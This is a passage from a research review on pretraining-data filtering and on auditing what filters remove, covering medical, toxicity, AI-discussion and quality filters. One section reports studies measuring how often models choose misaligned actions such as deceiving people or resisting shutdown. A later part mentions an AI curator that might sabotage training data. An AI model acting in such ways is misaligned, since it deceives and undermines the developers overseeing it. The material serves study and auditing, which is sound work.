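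They also tested the effect of wrong labels. Randomly flipping even a small share of them made the filter much less effective, though further errors mattered less once the error rate was high. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing far more text. In their experiments, this brought larger models closer to the desired combination of weak medical ability and strong general ability, but lowered performance overall. This approach trades precision for recall, as in *Deep Ignorance*.

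Document filtering had another drawback that knowledge tests would not detect. Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-removal model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, but it did not refuse ordinary questions notably more often. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

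Token filtering could take all the medical vocabulary out of every document without dropping any documents, so a table of document retention rates would show nothing missing. If the developer removed the tokens, n-gram counts would still show the change. If the developer instead masked the training loss on those tokens, the text would stay the same and comparing the pool with the kept set would reveal nothing. The auditor would then need the record of which tokens the developer had masked.

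### Biology's loss behind a steady average

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) includes figures that show a neighbouring field declining while the general average holds. Glarou and Jaggi also targeted medicine, using a document filter to remove the most strongly medical documents from FineWeb-Edu, up to 20% of its tokens. Their new method, DETER, adds active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting the most strongly medical of the removed documents.

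The table gives results for models with about a billion parameters. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text or correct answers, and every loss is relative to an unfiltered model. The last column gives the amount of medical text needed to bring the model back to the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers. RMU is a method that suppresses knowledge after training.

| Method | General text | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions | Tokens to recover |
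|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

With document filtering alone, the model predicted general text slightly better than the unfiltered model and did almost as well on general questions. Its loss on biology questions rose by 0.44, about a third of the rise in medicine. In three smaller models, the biology loss also rose, by 0.30 to 0.49, while the change on general questions ranged from −0.10 to +0.03. A developer who published only the general figures would report that filtering had done no harm. The general text was also a biased sample, because it consisted of held-out documents that would have passed the filter and so largely lacked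 the subjects that the filter removed.

These figures are less favourable to token filtering than Rathi and Radford's. Like document filtering, token filtering did about a third as much damage to biology as to medicine, so it was hardly more selective. However, Rathi and Radford compared the two methods at equal medical loss, while here token filtering suppressed medicine much more strongly than document filtering did.

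DETER was more selective, with a biology loss about a seventh of the medical loss, and undoing it took 20 times as much medical text as undoing filtering alone. That was still only 0.010% of the pretraining text. Suppression also makes classifier errors more harmful. If the classifier wrongly places a biology page among the most medical documents, the model loses that page from its ordinary training data and is also trained against it. Target documents that the classifier overlooks stay in the ordinary training data and are absent from the suppression set. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that the same classifier also sorted some of their test documents, so those tests may not reveal the filter's errors. They trained each model only once.

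The effect on biology ranges from no significant drop to a clear one across the four studies, probably partly because the filters removed different amounts of text. The choice of measure may also matter. Chen and colleagues and Rathi and Radford counted correct answers, and that count can stay the same even when a model gives those answers a lower probability. Glarou and Jaggi measured the probability of the right answer. Biology exams are also only a substitute for the fields most at risk. None of the four studies gives a separate score for public health or treats virology as a harmless subject to protect.

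### The case for over-filtering

The developers reply that over-filtering did little harm in their tests. In *Deep Ignorance*, no filter setting lowered MMLU scores by more than 1.8 points, and filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. Failing to remove a dangerous document is also harder to correct than removing a harmless one, because nobody can withdraw dangerous knowledge once a developer publishes a model's weights, whereas a user can supply missing harmless facts in the prompt. The team considers better precision an achievable engineering goal, but concedes that removing so much text may change a model in ways that standard benchmarks do not measure.

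Some researchers also propose ways to give specialists back what they lose. Rathi and Radford suggest offering a filtered model to the public and a full one to trusted users. *Deep Ignorance* suggests connecting a filtered model to a database of sensitive knowledge that only trusted users can search. Either arrangement could work for a virologist with credentials, but it would do less for someone who asks a free model about an outbreak in their town and doesn't know which facts the model lacks.

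Developers could gauge how serious this problem is before training by measuring what share of pages the filter keeps on subjects such as vaccination advice, outbreak reports and antibiotic use. A random sample of 300 pages per subject would be enough to estimate the loss to within six percentage points.

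## What does a model lose when the text is gone?

Removing a category of text does not always weaken a model on that subject, because other documents may teach the same things. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested this on the Pile, which keeps its sources separate. They trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on the whole collection and nine others, each without one type of source. They fine-tuned all ten on the same question-answering data and compared the models' scores on 27 sets of questions.

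| Source removed | Data left | Change on the most closely related questions | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed (medical papers) | 85% | −5.8% (biomedical) | −1.2% |
| Other academic papers | 87% | +2.2% (academic) | +0.2% |
| Books | 93% | +1.0% (books) | −2.7% |
| Common Crawl | 73% | −6.2% (web) | −4.8% |

Removing PubMed made biomedical answers worse. Removing the academic papers did not lower the academic scores, but removing Common Crawl lowered them by 5.9%, probably because general web pages cover many academic topics. The smaller differences may be chance, since there was only one model per dataset. Still, an auditor can't tell from a low retention rate alone whether the model changed.

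### Toxic text

Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models, some of them on versions of C4 filtered for toxicity with the Perspective API. Models trained on more strictly filtered data wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognising toxicity, even after fine-tuning on examples of hate speech. The strictest filter kept 61% of the data and lowered the average question-answering score by 2.7%. Having less data is unlikely to be the whole reason, because a quality filter that kept only 46% raised the average by 0.7%. The models trained with an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic pages, were the best at recognising toxicity.

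Developers now usually train a model further to behave well before releasing it, so its toxicity straight after pretraining matters less than it used to. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied toxicity after this later stage. They trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They trained each version twice, then tried several ways of making it less toxic, including steering and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Steering, as the model writes, shifts its internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives toxicity scores on one test, from 0 to 100.

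| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the C4 model at first but less toxic after every treatment. Steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, which raises its loss, so the fairest comparison considers both toxicity and loss. With weak steering, the 4chan model had a toxicity of 16.3 and a loss of 2.65. The C4 model needed strong steering to reach a toxicity of 19.8, and its loss was 2.88.

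Li and colleagues explain this through the way models store concepts. A model has fewer internal dimensions than concepts, so concepts have to overlap, and in a small artificial model the rarest ones overlapped most. If toxicity overlaps heavily with harmless concepts, suppressing it damages them too. More toxic examples give toxicity a more distinct representation, which is easier to suppress. But toxicity after steering rose again once 4chan made up more than 10% of the data. The 4chan models also trained on more text overall, so some of the benefit could come from the extra text or its informal style.

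*Safety Pretraining* reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Its researchers scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of them. They then gave the models safety training, trained them further on mathematics problems, and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. The model trained on unfiltered pages complied 38.8% of the time, compared with 43.8% for the one trained only on pages scored 0. Including rewritten versions of moderately harmful pages brought the rate down to 33.6%. The researchers think that a model trained without unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

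*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern before any safety training. Of four models with different training schedules, the one trained only on safe text was the most likely to continue a harmful prompt under ordinary sampling. All five researchers also worked on *Safety Pretraining* and reused its data, so this is not independent confirmation.

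In models tested straight after pretraining, filtering improved safety in Longpre's and Li's experiments but reduced it in Sam's. This is probably because the first two teams measured how offensive the models' text was, while Sam and colleagues measured whether the models complied with harmful requests, which a model can do politely. These findings don't contradict the biothreat experiments, in which filtering kept models from learning hazardous facts. Removing facts limits what a model can explain, whereas removing abusive or unsafe text affects what it recognises and how it responds.

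### Text about AI

Web text includes many descriptions of AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on such descriptions makes a model more likely to behave that way. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The first trained on unfiltered text. The second trained on text filtered with a blocklist, which removed most discussion of AI, along with fiction about malevolent machines. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, which the team replaced with repeats of other documents. The last two models trained on unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

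Each test question described a situation and offered the model two actions, one of which was misaligned (contrary to what the model's developers intended). The team wrote some questions from articles and others from textbooks. They based the synthetic documents only on the article questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after safety training |
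|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Removing the AI discussion lowered the misaligned share by 14 points at first, but by only 4 after safety training. The gap was 10 points when the prompt also told the model that it was an AI assistant. Adding good examples had a much larger and more lasting effect than removing text. The model trained on extra accounts of misaligned AI also ended up better than the unfiltered one, which resembles Li and colleagues' result for toxicity. But this depended on timing, and the final misaligned share was about 45% when the team added those accounts only near the end of pretraining.

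The effect of removal is less certain than these figures suggest. Choosing at random would give 50%, and the unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to pick an answer by its position. Because the team averaged over both orders of the answers, this tendency pulls the model's score towards 50% and may account for part of the 45%. The filtered model also scored closer to chance on personality tests, probably because it had learned little about how an AI system should behave. Tice and colleagues trained each version once. Their blocklist removed neutral discussion along with stories of misbehaviour, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

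A developer could accidentally make a change like this, for instance by using a filter that rejects fiction or forum debates. The change would barely show on ordinary benchmarks. After safety training, the filtered model averaged 48% across seven benchmarks, compared with 49% for the unfiltered model.

### Refusals in instruction data

Developers also filter instruction data, the example requests and answers they use after pretraining. Some of these examples show the model declining a harmful request. About 7% of the conversations in Tice and colleagues' collection (150,000 of 2.15 million) were safety examples. Refusals tend to be short, so a quality filter that favours long, informative answers could remove many of them without shrinking the collection much.

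*Safety Pretraining* gives indirect evidence of what refusals contribute. Adding synthetic refusals to the pretraining text reduced compliance with harmful requests by about a quarter, and adding moral lessons reduced it further. Removing refusals from instruction data may have a larger or smaller effect than adding them during pretraining. The experiment did show that testing for a loss straight after safety training can be too early. At that point, models with and without the special pretraining seemed about equally safe. The difference emerged only after the harmless mathematics training, which weakened the ordinary model's refusals far more.

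Any test of removing refusals must also account for the smaller dataset. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a suitable control. It reports fine-tuning models on four versions of 1,000 conversations that had passed content moderation: the complete set, a random half, and two sets filtered to remove examples that cause misbehaviour. In three of the four models tested, the random half added the most misalignment, more even than the complete set. If a model behaves worse after refusals are removed from its training data, the auditor therefore needs to compare it with a model whose data lost the same number of random examples.

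### Low-quality text

Two recent studies seem to disagree about whether quality filtering is needed. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, conclude that with enough computation it is best not to filter, whereas *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* says filters improve models by discarding bad text. The studies' experiments had different amounts of text available.

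| | *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* | Mohri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text before filtering | 32 trillion tokens | 670 million tokens |
| Repetition of text | None | Many passes |
| Main model sizes | 350 million parameters | 15 million to 1 billion parameters |
| Main measure | Accuracy on science questions | Loss on three English text collections |
| Best result | Usually with strict filtering | With no filtering, on larger models |

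Mohri and colleagues compared their unfiltered pool of text with five filtered versions. The unfiltered pool gave the worst results at low levels of computation and the best at high ones, reaching a loss of 3.37 with a billion-parameter model. It gave the best results only when models had at least 330 million parameters and trained for a long time. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the pool, about 14 million tokens, so training on 10 billion tokens took about 710 passes over the filtered text but only 15 over the full pool.

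In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, even the strictest selection left enough text that the model never trained on the same page twice. Skipping the worst pages helps when there is more text than a model can train on, but once the good pages run out, adding poor new ones can help more than repeating the good ones. Large models can learn something even from very poor text. When Mohri and colleagues added web pages with their words in random order, the 330-million-parameter model eventually did better than without them. A shuffled page still shows which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris".

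Most developers probably still have a reason to filter. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on an unfiltered pool of 240 trillion tokens might start to give better results than training on its filtered version at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. At the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, that is equivalent to training a trillion-parameter model on the whole pool about 700 times. The estimate extrapolates a long way from pools of at most 10 billion tokens.

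The result weakens one argument for removing minority-language text. Mohri and colleagues' English filter kept only 28% of the pool, yet large models trained on the whole pool eventually predicted English better than those trained on the filtered text. With enough computation, keeping the other languages need not harm English, although the experiment doesn't show how well the models learned those languages. A lower overall loss also doesn't mean that a model is safer.

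### What averages miss

As with a benchmark average, one small category barely affects a model's overall loss. If a category makes up a share e of the test text and losing its training documents raises the loss on it by Δ, the overall loss rises by

e × Δ.

For a category that makes up 0.1% of the test text, a rise in loss of one nat per token adds only 0.001 nats to the average loss. If the test text also went through the same filter, as in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the average may not change at all.

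*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* used a quality classifier to divide a collection of good text into tenths, from most to least typical of high-quality text. As the training data was filtered more strictly, models' loss fell steadily on the top tenth but rose sharply on the bottom tenth. The average loss over all ten fell at first and then rose, so moderate filtering improved the average while loss on the bottom tenth was already getting worse.

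Sam and colleagues' results include a similar case for accuracy. Their model with safety material throughout pretraining averaged 37.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 36.1% for the model trained only on safe text. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the scores were 12.7% and 6.0%, but this gap changed the average by less than one point because the seven tests were weighted equally. The cause of the drop in recall is unclear. A third model, which received the safety material only in the last 40% of its training, scored 5.8%, so including the material was not enough by itself to prevent it.

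### Training matched models

An auditor can measure the effect of a missing category directly by training two models that differ only in whether their data included it, then testing both on that category. The auditor replaces the removed documents with others from the pool, so both models train on the same number of tokens, and keeps the settings and random seed the same. The auditor also trains a third model with the same amount of randomly chosen text removed, to show how much of any change comes from changing the dataset at all.

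Suppose an auditor wants to know whether losing text in African American Language makes a model worse at detecting threats. The auditor tests both models on threats written in the dialect and on the same threats in standard English.

| | Trained with the dialect | Trained without it | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats in the dialect | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Threats in standard English | 85% | 84% | 1 point |

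In this invented example, the drop is 10 points in the dialect and 1 point in standard English. Subtracting the second from the first excludes any general decline in the model and leaves a dialect-specific loss of 9 points. A test in standard English alone would miss this loss. The auditor should run both tests again after safety training and after some ordinary fine-tuning, because differences can shrink at one stage and reappear at the next.

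Real filters often remove only part of a category. Li and colleagues' results show that the effect need not grow steadily with the amount of text, so the auditor should also train a model with the share that the filter actually kept. Repeated runs matter too. If scores vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of σ, and the auditor trains n models of each kind, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

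σ√(2/n).

With a σ of 2 points and two models of each kind, the standard error of the gap between them is 2 points, so a gap of less than about 4 points could be chance. Eight models of each kind would reduce that margin to about 2 points.

The computation required limits how often anyone can do this. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, which are used to train AI. Li and colleagues' models took at most 192 hours each. Briefly training a finished model on the missing category takes less computation. Tice and colleagues did something similar with a billion tokens, half of them synthetic documents, but adding documents late changed the base models more than spreading them throughout training did. This method can show that a model is sensitive to a category, but not how much the model lost from the original removal.

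Small models are affordable, but their results may not hold for large ones. In Mohri and colleagues' experiments, the 15-million-parameter model did better with most filters than with no filter, but the billion-parameter model did best with no filter. An auditor who relies on small models should repeat the comparison at several sizes and check whether the gap narrows or reverses as models grow.

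## How can removals that nobody recorded be found?

An auditor who has the unfiltered pool, the kept set and the filtering code can look for unrecorded losses by accounting for every document at every stage, rerunning the filter, reading what it removed and planting test documents to see whether they reach the kept set. This takes far less computation than training matched models, which measures the effect of a loss the auditor already knows about.

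### Accounting for every document

The most useful record is a removal log, with one line for each document the pipeline rejected. Each line lists the document's identifier, the stage and rule that rejected it, its score and the threshold. At 64 bytes a line, a log covering 5.4 billion documents would take up about 345 gigabytes, far less than the documents.

At each stage, the number of documents that enter should equal the number that pass plus the number logged as removed. The auditor also has to match document identifiers, because a stage can remove the right number of documents but the wrong ones, as FineWeb's faulty deduplication did. The identifiers should come from the source, such as the web address and crawl time, because a fingerprint of the text changes whenever a step edits the text.

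In *Fine PT-PT Web*, Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues (2026) published counts for most stages of a pipeline for European Portuguese. They processed 411 terabytes of data from the Portuguese Web Archive, collected between 1997 and 2024.

| Stage | Documents left (millions) | Share kept from the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Raw archive entries | 5,392.4 | |
| Web address filter | 3,440.8 | 64% |
| Text extraction | 1,653.8 | 48% |
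| Language filter and rules on form | 731.0 | 44% |
| Deduplication within collections | 147.7 | 20% |
| Quality classifier and deduplication across collections | 24.6 | 17% |

Several rows combine filters that do different things. The address filter removes Brazilian sites to keep the corpus European, but also removes adult sites and addresses containing banned keywords. The fourth row combines the rules on form with a language filter, which rejects pages whose estimated probability of being European Portuguese is below 0.799. Together, these filters removed 923 million documents, but the published counts don't show how many each removed.

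The last row, where the classifier and the final deduplication removed 123 million documents, is the hardest to interpret. Vinagre and colleagues attribute the drop to overlap between collections, but elsewhere in the paper they write that these two steps left 57% of the documents, not 17%. If 57% is the share that passed the classifier alone, the classifier removed about 64 million documents and deduplication about 60 million. Overlap would then explain only about half of the loss, and the rest would be text that the classifier judged poor. A removal log would show how many documents each step removed.

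Developers can also label documents instead of deleting them. The Portuguese team's software can keep every duplicate and record which group of copies it belongs to. An auditor can then see what deduplication would have removed and try other ways of choosing which copy to keep.

Some removals happen inside pages that stay in the corpus, so document counts don't show them. This pipeline removes email addresses, phone numbers and public IP addresses to protect privacy. Unless it makes exceptions, a page about poisoning could lose the poison helpline's number. An auditor can find these losses by comparing the text of a few hundred documents before and after each step.

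### Rerunning the filter

A complete log can still be wrong. To check it, the auditor draws random documents from the pool, runs the published code on them with the published settings and compares the decisions with the log. If a share x of the logged decisions is wrong, the probability that n random documents include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − x)ⁿ.

With 0.1% of decisions wrong, a sample of 3,000 documents has a 95% chance of including one.

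Some disagreements are harmless. Classifier scores can differ slightly between machines, so a page near the threshold may pass on one and fail on another. Methods that select documents randomly, such as DSIR, give the same result only with the same random seed. Deduplication needs a different check, because the copies of a sampled page are mostly outside the sample. For each sampled page that the log lists as a duplicate, the auditor looks up the copy that was supposed to replace it. If a later filter rejected that copy, the pipeline may have lost every version of the text.

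To find out what content is lost because of a rule, the auditor changes one setting and runs the filter again. Rerunning it unchanged shows only whether it followed its rules. Vinagre and colleagues tested one such change on a collection of news and government pages from 2015. They deleted very short lines and repeated lines from each page before applying the rules on form, and the number of pages that survived rose from 9.19 million to 10.94 million. The original filter had therefore rejected about 1.75 million pages because of menus, page numbers and repeated headlines. One was a news report that police had ruled out a crime in the deaths of a couple near Leiria, followed by a row of page numbers.

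### Reading a random sample of the removed set

Neither of these checks requires anyone to read the removed documents, so they won't reveal a kind of harm that nobody had in mind. For that, the auditor reads a random sample of the removed set. If a category makes up a share p of the removed documents, the probability that n random ones include none of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

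p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. An auditor who reads 1,000 random removals and finds no first-aid pages can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that first-aid pages make up less than about 0.3% of the removed set.

C4's blocklist removed about 30 million documents, of which 166,428 (0.55%) had been labelled as African American Language. A random sample of 1,000 removals would contain five or six of these on average, with a 0.4% chance of containing none. If only 42% of the labels are correct, the average number of documents actually in African American Language falls to 2.3, and the chance of finding none rises to 10%.

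An auditor may notice these documents and still be unable to tell whether the filter removed too many of them. A sample of 1,000 kept documents would contain 0.8 labelled ones on average, so an auditor might find five in the removed sample and one in the kept sample. Even if the dialect were equally common in both sets, at least five of the six would come from the removed sample about 11% of the time. With 5,000 documents from each set, the expected numbers are 28 and 4, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

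The sample of removed documents has to be random. Vinagre and colleagues instead took, for each filter, the 10,000 removed documents that were worst by that filter's own measure, such as the pages with the most repetition. They tested how well four language models predicted these documents and 10,000 random documents from the filtered output. Documents removed by two sets of rules on form were harder to predict than the output, which the team took as confirmation that these rules remove poor text. Documents removed for repetition were easier to predict, because repeated text is predictable.

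Worst cases show that a rule catches extremely bad text, but they show little about pages near the threshold, where most mistakes are likely. The 3/n rule also doesn't apply to worst cases. Predictability is a doubtful measure of quality here, since a model will predict a well-written page badly if it has seen little text in the page's dialect.

The paper also includes an example of a page removed by each rule. Some are worthless, such as a line inviting readers to download an app. Others are readable, including a notice of a three-day cinema festival and a page of news fragments, one of which reported that a council had approved an emergency plan to help poor residents pay for medicine and water. The news page failed because too many of its lines ended in an ellipsis. Vinagre and colleagues write that such documents would undermine the corpus. A single example can't show how often the ellipsis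 rule removes useful news, but it is a good reason to read a random sample of the pages that rule removed.

All of these samples and examples come from the rules on form. The paper shows none from the address filter, the language filter or the quality classifier, which are more likely than those rules to remove most of the text in a dialect or on a subject.

A simple random sample can also include too few documents from a rule that removes little. If the ellipsis rule accounts for 1% of all removals, a random sample of 1,000 removals will include only about ten of its documents. The auditor can instead draw 300 documents from each rule's removals. To estimate a category's share of the whole removed set, the auditor multiplies the category's share in each rule's sample by that rule's share of all removals, and adds up the results.

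### Searching for what the sample misses

To show that a category makes up no more than one in a million removed documents, an auditor using the 3/n rule would have to read three million of them and find no examples. At a minute per page, this would take one person about 25 years of full-time work. A category that rare could still matter, because in a removed set of five billion documents it would have 5,000 pages, which might be most of what the web contains on treating a rare poisoning.

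Lawyers have a similar problem when a lawsuit requires them to search hundreds of thousands of emails and hand over the relevant ones. They check the search with an elusion test. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, a guide from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, describes this test as reading a random sample of the documents that nobody plans to hand over or review. The share of relevant documents in the sample is the elusion rate.

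A patent dispute from 2023 shows how such a test can reassure people too easily. A company called Deal Genius read a random sample of 2,397 documents from its discard pile of 590,706 and found two that were relevant, an elusion rate of 0.08%. Its opponent then proposed one more search, for documents that mentioned a fan, a word beginning with "neck" and either of two surnames. The search found 28 documents, all of them relevant and none of them in the sample.

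In *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, Favro, the court's special master for disputes over evidence, also ordered the company to review the results of a further search. He questioned the reliability of the test and pointed to the huge number of irrelevant emails in the pile. His doubt is supported by the fact that a sample of 2,397 documents would contain 0.11 of the 28 documents on average, so it had an 89% chance of missing them all. Favro applied the 0.08% rate to the pile, which had since grown to 662,502 documents, and estimated that about 530 relevant ones remained. But finding two relevant documents in the sample is consistent with anything from about 70 to 2,000 in the pile.

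The usual sample size is part of the problem. Favro notes that lawyers typically read between 1,000 and 2,400 documents to get a margin of error of two percentage points. That margin is 25 times the elusion rate in this case. It would also be too wide for an auditor looking for a rare category of training text.

A low elusion rate can also occur alongside a severe loss, because it doesn't show how many documents of the same kind survived. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends sampling the documents that reviewers have classified as well as the discard pile. For a filter, this means sampling both the kept and the removed documents. If 0.08% of the 30 million documents that C4's blocklist removed were about first aid, the blocklist removed 24,000 such pages. That would leave 98% of the category if the kept set had a million of them, but only 20% if it had 6,000.

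The auditor should combine random sampling with targeted searches of both the removed set and the kept set. Specialists can suggest the first search terms, and ranking terms or clustering the removed documents can supply more. The auditor reads the results, takes new terms from them and searches again until nothing new turns up. The searches give a minimum for the number of relevant documents removed, because they miss pages that contain none of the search terms, and the random sample gives a maximum.

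### Planting known documents

The auditor can also add documents to the pool before filtering and check which ones survive. Because the auditor knows each planted document's topic, this test doesn't depend on a classifier that may mislabel rare categories. If none of 300 planted pages on overdoses survive, the retention rate for pages like these is below 1% with 95% confidence. If half survive, the margin of error is about six percentage points.

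An auditor can isolate a cause by planting documents in pairs. Suppose native speakers of a dialect write 300 pages of medical advice, and each page has a counterpart in standard English with the same content and length. The filter keeps both versions or removes both in 250 pairs, keeps only the standard version in 40, and keeps only the dialect version in 10. If dialect made no difference, the 50 unequal pairs would split about evenly, and a split of 40 to 10 would be extremely unlikely. The auditor could test the effect of format the same way, by writing the same advice as a forum post and as an encyclopedia entry.

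The planted documents must go through the whole pipeline. The auditor should add them as complete web pages, so that the text extractor processes them, and give them a range of realistic web addresses, because a blocklist may reject a page for its address alone. They must also be original, or deduplication may remove them as copies. The auditor keeps a list of them so that the developer can delete any that remain after filtering before training begins.

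Writing new examples of hazardous knowledge would be unwise, so the auditor can instead look up documents already in the pool, such as published papers that specialists have classified as dangerous or harmless. This also works for well-known public health pages.

Planting measures how the filter treats documents that the auditor thought to write. It doesn't show how many real pages of that kind the filter removed, and the planted pages may be tidier than real ones. If 90% of the planted pages pass the filter but a random sample of removals contains many real pages on the same subject, the planted pages were probably poor imitations.

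### When the curator may be hiding something

The checks so far rely on the curators, the people who filtered the data, not trying to hide anything. Suppose a company wants to secretly remove pages reporting injuries caused by its product. If it knows in advance which statistics the auditor will calculate, it can adjust the rest of the dataset to make those statistics look normal.

For example, suppose an auditor announces that it will compare the frequencies of 10,000 hashed n-grams and the retention rates of 576 combinations of topic and format. The company can delete the injury reports, then add back other health pages in the same formats from those its filter rejected, which returns the retention rates to their original values. It can usually bring the n-gram frequencies very close to their original values too, because it has millions of rejected pages to choose from and only 10,576 numbers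 to match. The same is true of any fixed set of published statistics, unless one of them counts the missing category directly.

The auditor should therefore choose the categories and samples only after the curator can no longer change the data. A cryptographic commitment makes this possible. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a 256-bit number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same number. If the curator publishes the hash of a dataset today and reveals the dataset next month, anyone can check that it hasn't changed.

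A Merkle tree lets a curator prove that a particular document was in a dataset without revealing the other documents, which would be necessary if the dataset had been hashed as one file. The curator hashes each document, hashes those results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains, which the curator publishes. To prove later that a document was included, the curator reveals it along with the neighbouring hash at each level, and anyone can use these to recalculate the published hash. For 5.4 billion documents the tree has 33 levels, so the hashes in each proof take up about a kilobyte.

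The curator commits to the pool, the removal log and the kept set. The auditor then selects documents at random, using numbers nobody could have predicted, such as the result of a later public lottery. The curator reveals the selected documents and their log entries, and the auditor reruns the filter on them. Random checks work well if a large share of the log is false. But hiding 5,000 injury reports in a pool of five billion documents takes only one false entry in a million, and a check of 3,000 documents would have a 99.7% chance of missing them all. The auditor must therefore also be able to name a category after the commitment and search the full pool for it, perhaps on the curator's own computers.

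A commitment can't reveal what the curator deleted before making it. If the pool comes from Common Crawl, the auditor can compare the committed version with the public original. Private sources, such as licensed books or users' conversations, have no public original to compare against. A commitment also doesn't prove that the developer trained the model on the committed data.

The curator may now be an AI system. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) write in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that Anthropic uses existing Claude models to help develop later ones, including by generating training data. Choosing the tests after the commitment works the same way whether the curator is a person or a model, because the auditor doesn't need to know why a category is missing or trust the curator's explanation.

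### Auditing without the pool

For many datasets, only the kept documents are available. Elazar and colleagues' tool, described earlier for counting terms, also has a search index that finds every document containing a given phrase or combination of phrases. Running the tool on ten large corpora took a machine with 224 processors and 882 gigabytes of memory, plus a separate cluster for the index.

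Some filters leave traces in the text they keep. Elazar and colleagues plotted document lengths and looked for spikes. Nearly 1% of the documents in the Pile are exactly 8,194 characters long, because a set of mathematics problems had been cut to that length. OSCAR has no documents shorter than 100 characters because its developers filtered them out. The shortest document in OpenWebText has 128 tokens, which suggests a similar cutoff. Their tool also helped the developers of another corpus, Dolma, find faults in an early version of their deduplication. A filter that removes a subject leaves no such trace, because pages on that subject come in all lengths.

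A search of the kept set can show that a subject is rare, but not whether a filter made it rare. For some corpora, the auditor can partly rebuild the unfiltered pool. C4, OSCAR and several others record the web address of each page, and Common Crawl, the source of those pages, is public. The auditor can draw random addresses from the same crawl, check which ones are in the corpus and use the original pages to calculate retention rates. This requires knowing which crawls the developers used.

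The corpus may also differ from what a model trained on. Elazar and colleagues match nine of the ten corpora with well-known models, but in six cases the model had trained on a different version or on private data. For example, Meta never released the training data for its first LLaMA model, so Elazar and colleagues examined RedPajama, an imitation of that data.

If a developer publishes no training text, the model's tokenizer may still provide some information. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and companies often publish theirs so that customers can estimate costs. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text into one token, and repeats this thousands of times. The ordered list of merges therefore reflects what was common in that text. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) use the list in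 *Data Mixture Inference* to work out the proportions of different languages and kinds of text.

Suppose the text is a mixture of English and program code, and a is the share of code. One pair of characters, "th", occurs 30,000 times per million characters in English and 5,000 times in code. Another pair, a semicolon followed by a new line, occurs 1,000 times in English and 25,000 times in code. If the tokenizer merged the semicolon pair first, it must have been at least as common as "th" in the mixture:

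1,000(1 − a) + 25,000a ≥ 30,000(1 − a) + 5,000a.

Solving this gives a ≥ 0.59, so at least 59% of the text was code. In general, if αᵢ is the share of category i and cᵢ(x) is how often pair x occurs in it, then for the merged pair m and every other pair p,

Σ αᵢcᵢ(m) ≥ Σ αᵢcᵢ(p).

Each merge adds more of these conditions, using pair counts updated for all earlier merges. The counts come from samples of each category and contain some error, so there may be no mixture that satisfies every condition exactly. The method finds the mixture that violates them least.

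Hayase and colleagues tested this on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. For ten languages, the typical error was about 0.015 percentage points (calculated from their average squared errors). For five sources, such as books, Wikipedia and academic papers, it was about 1.3 points. The method was also applied to commercial tokenizers, and it estimated that non-English text made up 3.2% of the data for GPT-3.5's tokenizer and 39% for GPT-4o's. For the first LLaMA model, it gave 0.0% for Chinese, Arabic and Hindi.

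The method could therefore detect that a developer had left out a major language, but not that a filter had removed English pages on overdoses. A 0.1% share of the text is far smaller than the typical error for English sources. For each category, the auditor also needs sample text that resembles the original. When Hayase and colleagues used Wikipedia articles as samples for tokenizers trained on general web pages, the typical error for ten languages rose from 0.015 to 1.7 points.

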